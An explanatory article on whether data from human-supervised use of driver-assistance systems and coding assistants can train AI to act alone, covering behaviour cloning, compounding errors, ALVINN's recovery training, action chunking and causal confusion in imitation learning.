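# Does data from human-supervised use prepare an AI system to act alone?

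## How does data from assisted use differ from data about working alone?

In assisted use, a person watches an AI system and can correct, reject or override what it does. Examples are a driver who keeps an eye on a car that steers itself and a programmer who reads a machine's code before adopting it. In autonomous action, no person checks each step or stands ready to take over. Many arrangements lie between the two, so *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, treats autonomy as a matter of how much a robot depends on human help to carry out a task, recover from trouble and keep operating.

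Developers often release the assisted version of a product first. Its use can leave a supervised log, a record of the situations the system encountered, what it proposed, how the person responded and the outcome. Later systems can learn from such logs, and some already do. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company began on 24 April 2026 to train its models on what individual users type into its coding assistant, Copilot, and on what Copilot produces for them, unless they opt out. It is much less clear whether such records can teach a system to work without supervision.

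### A lane-keeping car and a coding assistant

Driver-assistance systems and coding assistants are two examples of AI used under human supervision. A driver-assistance system keeps a car in its lane and holds its distance from the vehicle ahead while an attentive driver watches the road. A coding assistant is a language model that reads a project's files, runs commands and writes code on request, and its user accepts, edits or rejects the work.

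For cars there is a standard vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to the role that the human, the automation and the rest of the vehicle each play. The lane-keeping car is at Level 2. In the wording of NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), an order from the US road-safety regulator, a Level 2 system can control steering and speed together under some circumstances, but the driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 4 the system does all the driving and all the watching within certain circumstances, for instance inside a limited service area, and needs no human ready to take over. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart for the public, puts the contrast more bluntly: at Level 2 "you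 drive, you monitor", and at Level 4 the system drives and "you ride". (Some cars have a weaker lane-keeping feature that gives a momentary nudge when the car strays. SAE leaves it out of the levels altogether, because it does not perform any of the driving on a sustained basis.)

Two public datasets show what these logs contain. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 clips of takeovers, in which a driver takes control from the system, by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. It combines video of the road with steering and pedal inputs, the system's commands and plans, the car's position in its lane, and the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions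 with coding assistants from open-source developers who agreed to the logging. Each log records the user's request, the assistant's commands and edits, and the user's reply, and links them to the code the user finally committed (saved to the project's permanent history).

The two entries below are fictional, but they use the kinds of information that these datasets hold.

| | Lane-keeping car | Coding assistant |
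|---|---|---|
| Situation | Motorway, 105 km/h; car close to the centre of its lane; vehicle ahead 38 m away and slowing | User asks for a repair to a "save" button that does nothing; project files and earlier conversation |
| System's proposal | Hold the lane, keep almost the same speed | Edits to two files, and a message that the button now works |
| Human response | Driver presses the brake; assistance switches off 0.08 s later | User replies that the button still does nothing, and attaches a screenshot |
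| Result | The cars go on closing for two seconds, then the gap steadies | Assistant redoes one edit; user commits it and deletes the other |

Both entries are missing information, though they look complete. The car's entry doesn't explain why the driver braked. The driver may have seen brake lights three vehicles ahead, or may have wanted the next exit. Wang and Zhou needed people to watch the clips to separate such cases, and they kept only 6,206 of the 16,446 for their analysis. They excluded takeovers that led into a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light, along with clips whose context was unclear. A program that treated every takeover in the raw log as a sign of dissatisfaction with the system would therefore often be wrong.

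Even the record of what was happening on the road can be wrong. Among 323 safety-critical clips in which a car was closing fast on the vehicle ahead, Wang and Zhou found 97 in which that vehicle was visible on the video but absent, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. They could not tell which component was at fault. If a system were trained on those signals alone, its data would show drivers braking hard for little apparent reason.

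The coding entry has its own gap, since Baumann and colleagues do not collect images that users attach. If a user attaches a screenshot to a complaint, their dataset keeps only the complaint. They also miss sessions in which the user discarded all the work, because those logs never become public. The sessions they did capture have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, as judged by a language model. In one of their hypothetical cases, if 20% of all sessions were unseen failures that scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

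Neither entry shows what the system would have done if the person had not acted. The car might have braked by itself half a second later. Researchers in causal inference usually call this unseen outcome a counterfactual, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes as what would have happened in hindsight.

Data from assisted use also includes hours in which the person does nothing, which may indicate approval or inattention. SAE's levels of driving automation describe the role that a design expects of the human, so a driver who neglects the road still counts as the driver. Baumann and colleagues found the same ambiguity in coding data. When the assistant wrote practically everything that the user committed, 65.0% of its output survived into the project, compared with 55.9% when the two shared the writing. The higher rate could mean that the assistant's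 work was better, but it could equally mean that users checked it less closely, and Baumann and colleagues don't choose between these explanations.

### Demonstrations, judgements and takeovers

A supervised log mixes several kinds of human contribution, and they carry different information.

In a demonstration, the human acts. The lane-keeping car records one whenever its owner drives with the assistance off. Coding logs also contain demonstrations. In a quarter of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the human wrote all the committed code, and the assistant only explained things, helped with debugging or did housekeeping. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) contrasts demonstrations, which do not depend on anything the system tried, with corrections, which improve an imperfect attempt.

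In corrections and acceptances, a person judges what the system has done or proposed, and keeps, changes or refuses it without taking over the whole task. How much the system can learn depends on the form of the judgment. A thumbs-down rules out only one answer, whereas an edit contains the preferred answer. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robots that learn from human feedback, describes this as a trade-off. Evaluations alone give limited guidance about what to do, so the robot has to explore more by itself. Corrections and demonstrations are more direct but take more human effort.

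Coding logs contain many user judgements. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by supplying missing information, redirecting the approach, undoing or refusing the work, or reporting that the result was broken. In all these cases, the assistant normally carries on with the job.

In a takeover, the human replaces the system partway through. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this removes a comparison available after a correction, when a learner has both the system's attempt and the improved version. Anyone who wants to make that comparison after a takeover has to estimate what the system would have done. But the human's actions from that point are an unusually valuable demonstration, because they begin in a situation that the system got into and that a person in control from the start might never have reached.

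The boundary between assisted and human driving is also not sharp. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Still, if a training program used the on/off flag to label who was driving, it would in these cases attribute the start of the driver's response to the system, and that is arguably the most important part.

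### How a system learns from a log

Training produces a policy, which is the rule (usually a trained network) that turns what a system observes into its next action. For the car, the observation might be the camera image and the current speed, and the action a turn of the wheel. For the coding assistant, the observation is the conversation and files so far, and the action is the next command or piece of text. If $s$ stands for the situation and $a$ for the action, a simple policy is a function $a = \pi(s)$. More generally, a policy gives each possible action a probability.

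The most direct way to get a policy out of a log is behaviour cloning, which trains it to predict the action a human took in each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the procedure. The developer collects demonstrations, for example from the logs of a human operator, and picks a form for the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Then comes a loss function $\ell$, a measure of how far the policy's choice is from the human's. A computer adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss over the $N$ recorded moments as small as it can:

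$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, the same technique that teaches a program to label photographs, and its simplicity is much of its appeal. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the right action in any situation. The formula scores each moment separately and has no term for what happens next.

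Training on a supervised log also requires deciding whose actions to copy. In the lane-keeping car's log, the system did the steering for most of an hour on the motorway. Copying that steering would roughly reproduce the existing system, including its need for a driver. Copying only the human's actions would limit the training data to the stretches of manual driving and the few seconds after each takeover.

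Reinforcement learning works by trial. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward $R$, which is higher when things go well. Training makes the actions that lead to higher reward more likely. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h} \gamma^{h} R(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

where $h$ counts the steps and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards weigh less. Here consequences do enter the calculation, because an action that leads to a bad situation ten steps later lowers the total.

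Logs of supervised use don't record rewards, so someone has to construct them from the human responses. The survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback describes two ways of using takeovers. Some researchers treat a takeover as a negative reward for whatever the system had just been doing. Others ignore the takeover and train on what the human did afterwards. With the first method, the system learns that something was wrong but not what would have been right, and with the second, roughly the reverse.

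### Why transfer is expected, and why it is doubted

One reason to expect data from assisted use to help a system act alone is that the task is the same. A bend in the road has the same radius whether or not anyone is holding the wheel, and a broken save button needs the same repair. Logs of people and machines handling such tasks should therefore be useful to a machine that will handle them alone.

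Data from assisted use could also be plentiful. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, manufacturers have already installed Level 2 systems on millions of vehicles. Many of these cars have limited ability to record what the automation was doing or send that record to the manufacturer, so not all of the driving produces usable data. But researchers can collect a lot themselves. *OpenLKA* (2025), an open dataset, contains 389.1 hours of lane-keeping data from 62 production models. It cites field reports of systems that drift or switch off on sharp curves, on worn lane markings and in bad weather. If drivers take over in those conditions, the logs will include examples of people handling situations that the automation could not.

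Assisted use also provides data from real work, whereas programming tests for AI mostly consist of tidy, self-contained problems. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, ahead of requests to write new code. There is some direct evidence that training on this kind of data helps. After GitHub added Microsoft employees' interactions to Copilot's training data, users accepted more of its suggestions in several programming languages. This is a gain in assisted use, though, since an acceptance rate can only be measured when a person is there to accept suggestions.

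In assisted use, the human is part of the system that produces the data. At Level 2 of SAE International's scale of driving automation, the driver is responsible for detecting objects and events and responding to them. A thousand kilometres without a crash is therefore the result of what the car and the driver did together, and the log does not show how much each contributed. Removing the driver takes away that contribution and also changes which situations arise, because a small drift that the driver would have stopped at once can grow into a large one.

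The human input also varies. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects methods that learn a driving policy from takeovers, partly because they perform well only when an expert takes over consistently. Average drivers in their own cars cannot be expected to do that, because some brake earlier than others and the same driver's timing may vary within a week.

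In sessions with Claude Code, a widely used coding assistant, Baumann and colleagues found that the assistant stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in about half. When someone noticed a problem, it was usually the user. A new assistant trained only on the code that users kept would learn from the results of their checking, but would have very few examples of an assistant doing the checking itself.

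## Why do small errors grow when nobody corrects them?

A policy cloned from human driving never matches the human exactly. If the lane-keeping car is travelling at 105 km/h and points one degree away from the direction of its lane, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. On an ordinary motorway, it crosses the lane marking within about two seconds. Without a driver to steer the car back, the policy has to correct the drift itself, and its training data contains very few examples of that.

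### What a good driver's record leaves out

Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their logs contain few examples of a car with a wheel on the lane marking, and even fewer of how to steer back. Once a policy trained on these logs lets the car drift, the camera images differ from those it learned from, and its next action is more likely to be wrong.

Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those that occur in use. Snow can cause it for a policy trained in summer. A policy's own actions can also cause it, because each action affects what the policy observes next. A program that labels photographs doesn't cause covariate shift this way, since a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph.

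*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned from a person playing a racing game to predict the steering angle from the screen image. It predicted well, even on images held back from training. But when it drove, it failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data from the human's driving fixed this. The failures almost vanished with DAgger, a method in which the teacher also labels the situations that the learner's own driving produces. The teacher provided the same number of examples, so the improvement came from which situations the data covered.

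### How ALVINN learned to recover

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) presented a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and its output was one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated scenes showing the road from many positions and angles. The correct answer for each scene was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so the training data included examples of how to recover from off-centre positions. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

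The scenes took hours of computing to generate and did not always resemble real roads closely enough. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau replaced them with about five minutes of real driving, during which the network learned to copy a person's steering. This brought back the problem that a good driver keeps to the centre of the road, so the network would get no examples of how to return to it.

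One remedy, which the project rejected, was to have the driver swerve on purpose. Pomerleau explains in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that the network would learn to swerve off the road as well as back onto it unless somebody switched learning off during each departure. Swerving in enough different circumstances would also take a long time, and it would be dangerous in traffic.

Instead, software made off-centre views out of the centred ones. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that one real image became fifteen training examples. A later version used random shifts and rotations. Each altered image also needed a new steering answer, which the software computed by aiming the van at the point the human had been heading for. If that point lies a distance $l$ ahead and a distance $d$ to the side of where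 the van would end up by driving straight, the van should follow an arc of radius

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

For a point 20 metres ahead and half a metre to the side, this gives a gentle arc with a radius of about 400 metres.

Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 metres of a paved bicycle path. The first, trained only on the original images, soon drove off the right-hand side. The second, also trained on altered images, stayed on the path, on average 28.9 centimetres to the right of centre. The third had the altered images and a store of 200 varied examples, which kept recent ones from dominating its training. Its average offset was 2.7 centimetres. The training run had ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to overlearning that turn, so the test does not isolate the value of recovery examples.

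The method also depends on roads being nearly flat, which lets software work out how the view would change from half a metre further left, and on a formula that gives the right steering response. Shifting an image leaves one edge missing, and the first way of filling it in produced smears whose length was closely related to the correct steering. The network came to rely on the smears and drove poorly without them. A more realistic way of filling the edge reduced the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 to 2.2 output units.

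Shifted views don't cover every gap either. For example, short training drives contained few passing cars, and meeting one could make the steering erratic. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1992) added modelled examples of such rare situations. A network trained with them on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles. Doing something similar for a coding assistant is much harder, because no simple formula gives what a good programmer would type after an arbitrary wrong edit.

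### How fast the cost can grow

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the total penalty for such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. They considered a task of $T$ steps and a cloned policy that errs with average probability $e$ per step in the situations the expert visits. The penalty for each step is at most 1. For simplicity, let it be 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one.

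Suppose a human restores the situation after every mistake. Each step then begins in a situation like those in the training data, so the chance of a mistake stays at $e$. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is $eT$.

Now remove the human. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. To make its first mistake at step $t$, the policy must act correctly $t-1$ times and then err, which has probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. In the worst case it is lost from then on, and that step and all later ones cost 1 each, which makes $T-t+1$. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding up over all possible first mistakes gives

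$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; e\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{eT(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; eT^2$$

The first inequality holds because $(1-e)^{t-1}$ is at most 1. Roughly, one factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps where a mistake can happen and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

The full $eT^2$ is possible if the errors come early. Since $e$ is an average over the task, a policy could err with probability $eT$ at the first step and never afterwards. If that one mistake ruins all $T$ steps, the expected number of ruined steps is $eT \times T$. The table shows the results for $e = 0.001$, or one error per thousand steps on average.

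| Steps $T$ | Human restores the situation each time ($eT$) | Equal risk at each step, no recovery after the first error | Upper limit ($eT^2$, at most $T$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 100 steps, the same policy costs 0.1 with a human to restore the situation and up to 10 without one.

Real tasks usually lie somewhere in between, because many mistakes are recoverable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) measures how recoverable they are with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. Suppose the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the run. Letting the learner act for one more step adds at most $ue$ to the cost on average, because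 the extra action is wrong with probability $e$ and then adds at most $u$. Replacing the expert with the learner at all $T$ steps, one step at a time, therefore adds at most $ueT$ on average.

If an expert could always repair a mistake with three steps lost in total, $u$ would be 3 and the extra cost over 100 steps would be at most 0.3. If some mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again $eT^2$. For a coding assistant, $u$ is small for a misspelt command that produces an error message and large for deleting the only copy of a database.

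This better bound has a condition that a supervised log does not satisfy by itself. In the bound, $e$ is the error rate in the situations the learner gets into, whereas behaviour cloning makes the error small in the expert's situations. The two sets of situations stay close together while a driver keeps correcting the car, but they can separate once the driver is gone. The policy therefore has to have learned how to recover from its own mistakes, and it isn't enough that a human could recover from them.

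### Whether a better learner could avoid it

The argument so far assumes a given error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how far a learner can reduce the cost with a fixed amount of data. They considered a task with $|S|$ possible situations and $N$ complete demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Behaviour cloning then has an error rate of about $|S|/N$, which gives a cost of about $|S|T^2/N$. They proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor on every such task, even if it can ask the expert what to do during $N$ runs of its own.

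The proof uses situations the learner has never encountered, where it doesn't know what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed tasks in which a wrong guess in such a situation leads to further losses. Their learner also has to treat every situation separately, so nothing it learns in one helps in another. Quadratic growth is avoidable if the learner knows exactly how actions change the situation, as it would with a perfect simulator. The loss of their method for that case grows at most as $T^{3/2}$.

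*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a more optimistic result from Foster and colleagues (2024), who showed that a longer task need not make imitation worse if training uses the log loss. This loss, the usual choice for training language models on text, grows as the policy gives less probability to the action the expert took. The result has two main conditions. As the task gets longer, the total reward at stake must stay within a fixed range, and the set of policies the learner chooses from must not become more complicated.

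These conditions remove both factors of $T$. If a whole task is worth 1 point, a mistake can lose at most 1 point instead of $T$. If the same rule applies at every step, a longer demonstration contains more examples of it, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. The lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues doesn't contradict the newer result, because in the tasks they constructed, every step has its own points to lose and situations share no common rule.

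Text and tool calls fit this theory fairly well. A tool call, such as a command to run a program's tests, is a string of symbols like any other text, and a repaired "save" button either works at the end or doesn't. The theory therefore gives no general reason to think that cloning must fail on long tasks like these. But it assumes that the demonstrations come from an expert who completes the task. The assistant's side of a coding log doesn't meet this assumption, because users often had to redirect or correct the work.

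### Why steering is harder than text

The bounds for text depend on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this is not feasible when actions are continuous. A learner can pick the same word as a human, but if the human turns the wheel by 2.30 degrees, the learner may turn it by 2.31. If every such difference counts as an error, $e$ is close to 1 and the bounds are too loose to be useful. For steering, it makes more sense to measure how far the learner is from the human's path and whether that distance grows.

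A simple model shows what can happen. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the path the human would have taken. At each step the policy adds a small slip $d$, and the car and policy together multiply the existing distance by $\lambda$:

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + d$$

If the car slips one millimetre per step, then after 100 steps it is about one centimetre off when $\lambda = 0.9$, ten centimetres off when $\lambda = 1$, and about 138 metres off when $\lambda = 1.1$. With $\lambda = 1.1$ the error grows exponentially, which in the long run is far worse than $T^2$.

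Small errors can grow even in stable systems, not only in unstable ones like a broom balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when a smooth, predictable expert controls it. They proved that for some tasks of this kind, every smooth, predictable learner that chooses each action from the current situation has an exponentially larger error in use than on the expert's data. Adding random noise to the learner's actions doesn't help if the noise is the same in every situation.

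In the proof, the learner has two possible systems, each with its own expert, and too little data to tell them apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly. A policy that imitates well has to react to deviations, and a reaction that stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. In terms of the simple model, the policy's own corrections push $\lambda$ above 1.

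This is a worst case, and steering often goes well. Pomerleau reports that ALVINN networks drove up to 22 miles without a human taking over. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids most of the growth if the expert's data is spread widely enough around the usual path. ALVINN's shifted images arguably spread its training data in a similar way. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially.

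Simulations on one of the difficult but stable systems showed the same pattern. Errors built up strongly under ordinary behaviour cloning and less under a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Doing nothing led to larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and in the end it did better than every learned policy.

### Acting in chunks and adding noise

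In stable systems, errors grow partly because an imperfect policy reacts too often. In action chunking, the policy looks once, predicts several actions and carries out a number of them before looking again. Robot developers already used this technique for other reasons, but Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that it can also stop errors from growing. During each chunk, a stable system has time to settle because the policy cannot respond to a disturbance and amplify it. With long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the task. The chunks can usually be short, because the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system.

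Zhang and colleagues tested this on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. They trained policies on 100 expert demonstrations and varied how many of the predicted actions the robot carried out before observing again. Carrying out slightly more actions between observations raised the success rate sharply. The number of actions the policy had learned to predict mattered much less, as the theory implies, because a policy that predicts eight actions but carries out only one before observing again still reacts at every step.

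The guarantee requires a system that settles by itself. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition, because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to the position the policy outputs. A car does not meet it, because a car that has drifted won't return to its lane if the steering wheel is held still. A driving policy may come closer if it outputs a planned path for a conventional controller to follow, but long chunks would delay its response to a braking vehicle ahead.

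For systems that may not settle by themselves, Zhang and colleagues use a computer to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The expert responds to the results, and they record the action the expert chose, without the added noise. The learner therefore sees how to recover without learning to copy the disturbance, which removes one of Pomerleau's objections to deliberate swerving. They leave the other demonstrations undisturbed because a learner trained only on noisy runs can end up imitating a slightly different path. The method assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances and that both the expert and the system respond smoothly.

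In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, enough noise improved the cloned policy about as much as methods that repeatedly collect new labels from the expert. With a simulated humanoid, noise was more reliable than those methods, partly because their early policies performed so badly that they led to unhelpful situations. Zhang and colleagues also tried noise on the tool-hanging task, with only 50 demonstrations, and found that it could add to the benefit of chunking.

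A developer can apply chunking to an existing log, since it only changes how the policy predicts and acts. But the developer has to add noise while the expert is working, and on a public road that would create the same danger that ruled out swerving for ALVINN.

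## How can a model learn the wrong cause from correct behaviour?

A policy can learn the wrong reason for an action even if every action in the log is right. Suppose the driver of the lane-keeping car always brakes when traffic slows or a pedestrian steps out. The log records the braking and the camera image, but not which part of the image made the driver brake. If something else in the image always accompanies braking, the policy can predict the driver's actions from that instead. This is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

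### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera inside a car films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns from the whole image. A second network with the same design learns from the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well on recordings, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after somebody brakes, the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

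The light is an easier cue than the pedestrian, who may be small or partly hidden. Braking lasts for many video frames, and the light correctly predicts it in all but the first. Testing on new recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because a human worked the brake in those too, so the light is just as reliable. It becomes unreliable only when the policy controls the brake.

In the notation of causal inference, the log shows $p(a \mid s)$, the probability of the expert's action $a$ when the observation happens to be $s$. For a policy acting alone, the relevant quantity is $p(a \mid do(s))$, the probability of $a$ when somebody sets $s$ from outside, which is called a causal intervention. If an experimenter switched on the dashboard light by hand, a good driver would not brake, so the light has no effect on $p(a \mid do(s))$, however closely it follows braking in the log.

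De Haan and colleagues looked for this effect in five simulated tasks: getting a car out of a valley, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained experts by reinforcement learning and recorded them. Some policies learned from the ordinary observations, while others also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a digit in the corner of the screen. The previous action is a nuisance variable because it is correlated with the expert's next action but doesn't cause it.

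Policies trained on ordinary observations approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that also saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, these policies predicted the expert's actions in new recordings more accurately than the first group did, but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce a similar result from a 2019 study by Dequan Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Policies that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than policies that did not. When driving, however, they covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

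### Finding out which inputs to ignore

Covering the light would solve the problem, but somebody has to know that the light is misleading. De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage method to find out.

The first stage describes each observation by $n$ separate variables, any of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action. This gives $2^n$ possible causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to the action. A single network learns a policy for all of them. For each training example, the program draws a random list $G$ of ones and zeros and multiplies the variables by it, so that a zero blanks out a variable. The network then predicts the action from what is left:

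$$a = f(s \odot G,\; G)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can distinguish a blanked variable from one whose value happens to be zero.

The second stage chooses among the graphs by targeted trials. The program runs the policy with one choice of $G$, records the total reward, and estimates how much each variable helps or hurts. It then tries more promising choices. Estimating each effect separately avoids trying every combination of variables, and the 30 variables in Pong have over a billion combinations. If there is no reward to measure, the expert can instead show what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

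In the valley and hopping tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. In Pong and UpNDown, the method did as well as policies trained without the digit. Asking the expert worked in the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games. The method depends on variables that each describe one thing, and performance fell when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed them. They tested it only on nuisance variables they had added themselves.

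The researchers also tested whether recordings alone could reveal the causes. A common approach looks for variables that still help to predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. In the valley task, even the true causes failed this test, because the car's current position follows from its previous position, speed and action, and so adds almost no information to them. The method therefore needs trials, but with a real car some of those trials would use a policy that ignores pedestrians.

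### Repeating the last action

A policy can often work out the previous action even when no digit on the screen shows it. For example, two successive camera images show whether the car is moving. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, and the log has ten entries per second. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong in only one of the 600 entries, when the light turns green, but if it drove the car, it would never leave the light.

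In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from its observations. To test for it, they trained policies on six simulated robots and removed information such as speeds from the observations, so the policies had to estimate it from the last two.

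A separate network then predicted each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the hopping robot, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The clone generally fell furthest short of the expert's reward in the tasks where it repeated itself most. One simulated walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and some simulated runners never started moving.

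Policies given only a single observation, without the history, did even worse in five of the six tasks, so Wen and colleagues kept the history but tried to remove traces of the previous action. During training, a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the policy network's internal features, and the policy network is penalized when the adversary succeeds. On its own, this also removes information the policy needs, because the next action usually resembles the previous one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the next action. Removing information that the two actions share then no longer reduces the penalty, so training removes only what is specific to the previous action.

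For the hopping robot, the adversary increased the policy's mean squared error in predicting the expert's actions about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but the reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683. Adding a penalty on the amount of information passing through the network raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The method did not yet significantly improve policies that learn from images, as a car with cameras would have to.

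### A stopped car stays stopped

The inertia problem is a similar failure involving speed. A driving policy needs the car's speed as an input, but while a car waits at a light, almost every log entry pairs zero speed with no throttle. A policy trained on these logs can learn to apply no throttle because the speed is zero, which keeps the car stopped.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues found this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in one town by an expert program. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without trying to move, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. Poor demonstrations are an unlikely explanation, because the expert program knew the exact position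 of every car and pedestrian.

The table shows their results on streets without traffic, as percentages of runs. Runs that ended in a collision make up the rest.

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Out of time, 10 hours | Out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Training town, new weather | 98.7 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
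| New town, familiar weather | 66.0 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| New town, new weather | 90.7 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 42.0 |

With ten times as much data, the policy ran out of time in 42% of runs in the new town with new weather, up from 4%. But in the same town with familiar weather, the extra data helped slightly. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the harm to a lack of variety. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so additional hours mainly add more examples of those behaviours, including waiting.

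Their partial remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages it to use visual signs of speed, such as free road ahead, and to depend less on the speedometer reading. In the new town with new weather, average success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that simply applying more throttle is not a solution, because it makes collisions more likely.

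### Is the problem really about causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that these failures are covariate shift caused by feedback. For example, when a driving policy brakes once by mistake, its next observation includes that braking. In the training data, braking was nearly always followed by more braking, so the policy brakes again, and the car ends up in a situation the expert never encountered.

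Spencer and colleagues object to the word "confounder". De Haan and colleagues use it for the previous situation and action, which influence both what the policy observes and what the expert does next. But Spencer and colleagues point out that the policy in these experiments observes everything relevant, so $p(a \mid s)$ and $p(a \mid do(s))$ are equal. Behaviour cloning will then find the right policy if it has unlimited data covering every situation and a network capable of representing the expert's policy. According to this account, the dashboard light misleads a network only because the data is limited or the network is unsuitable.

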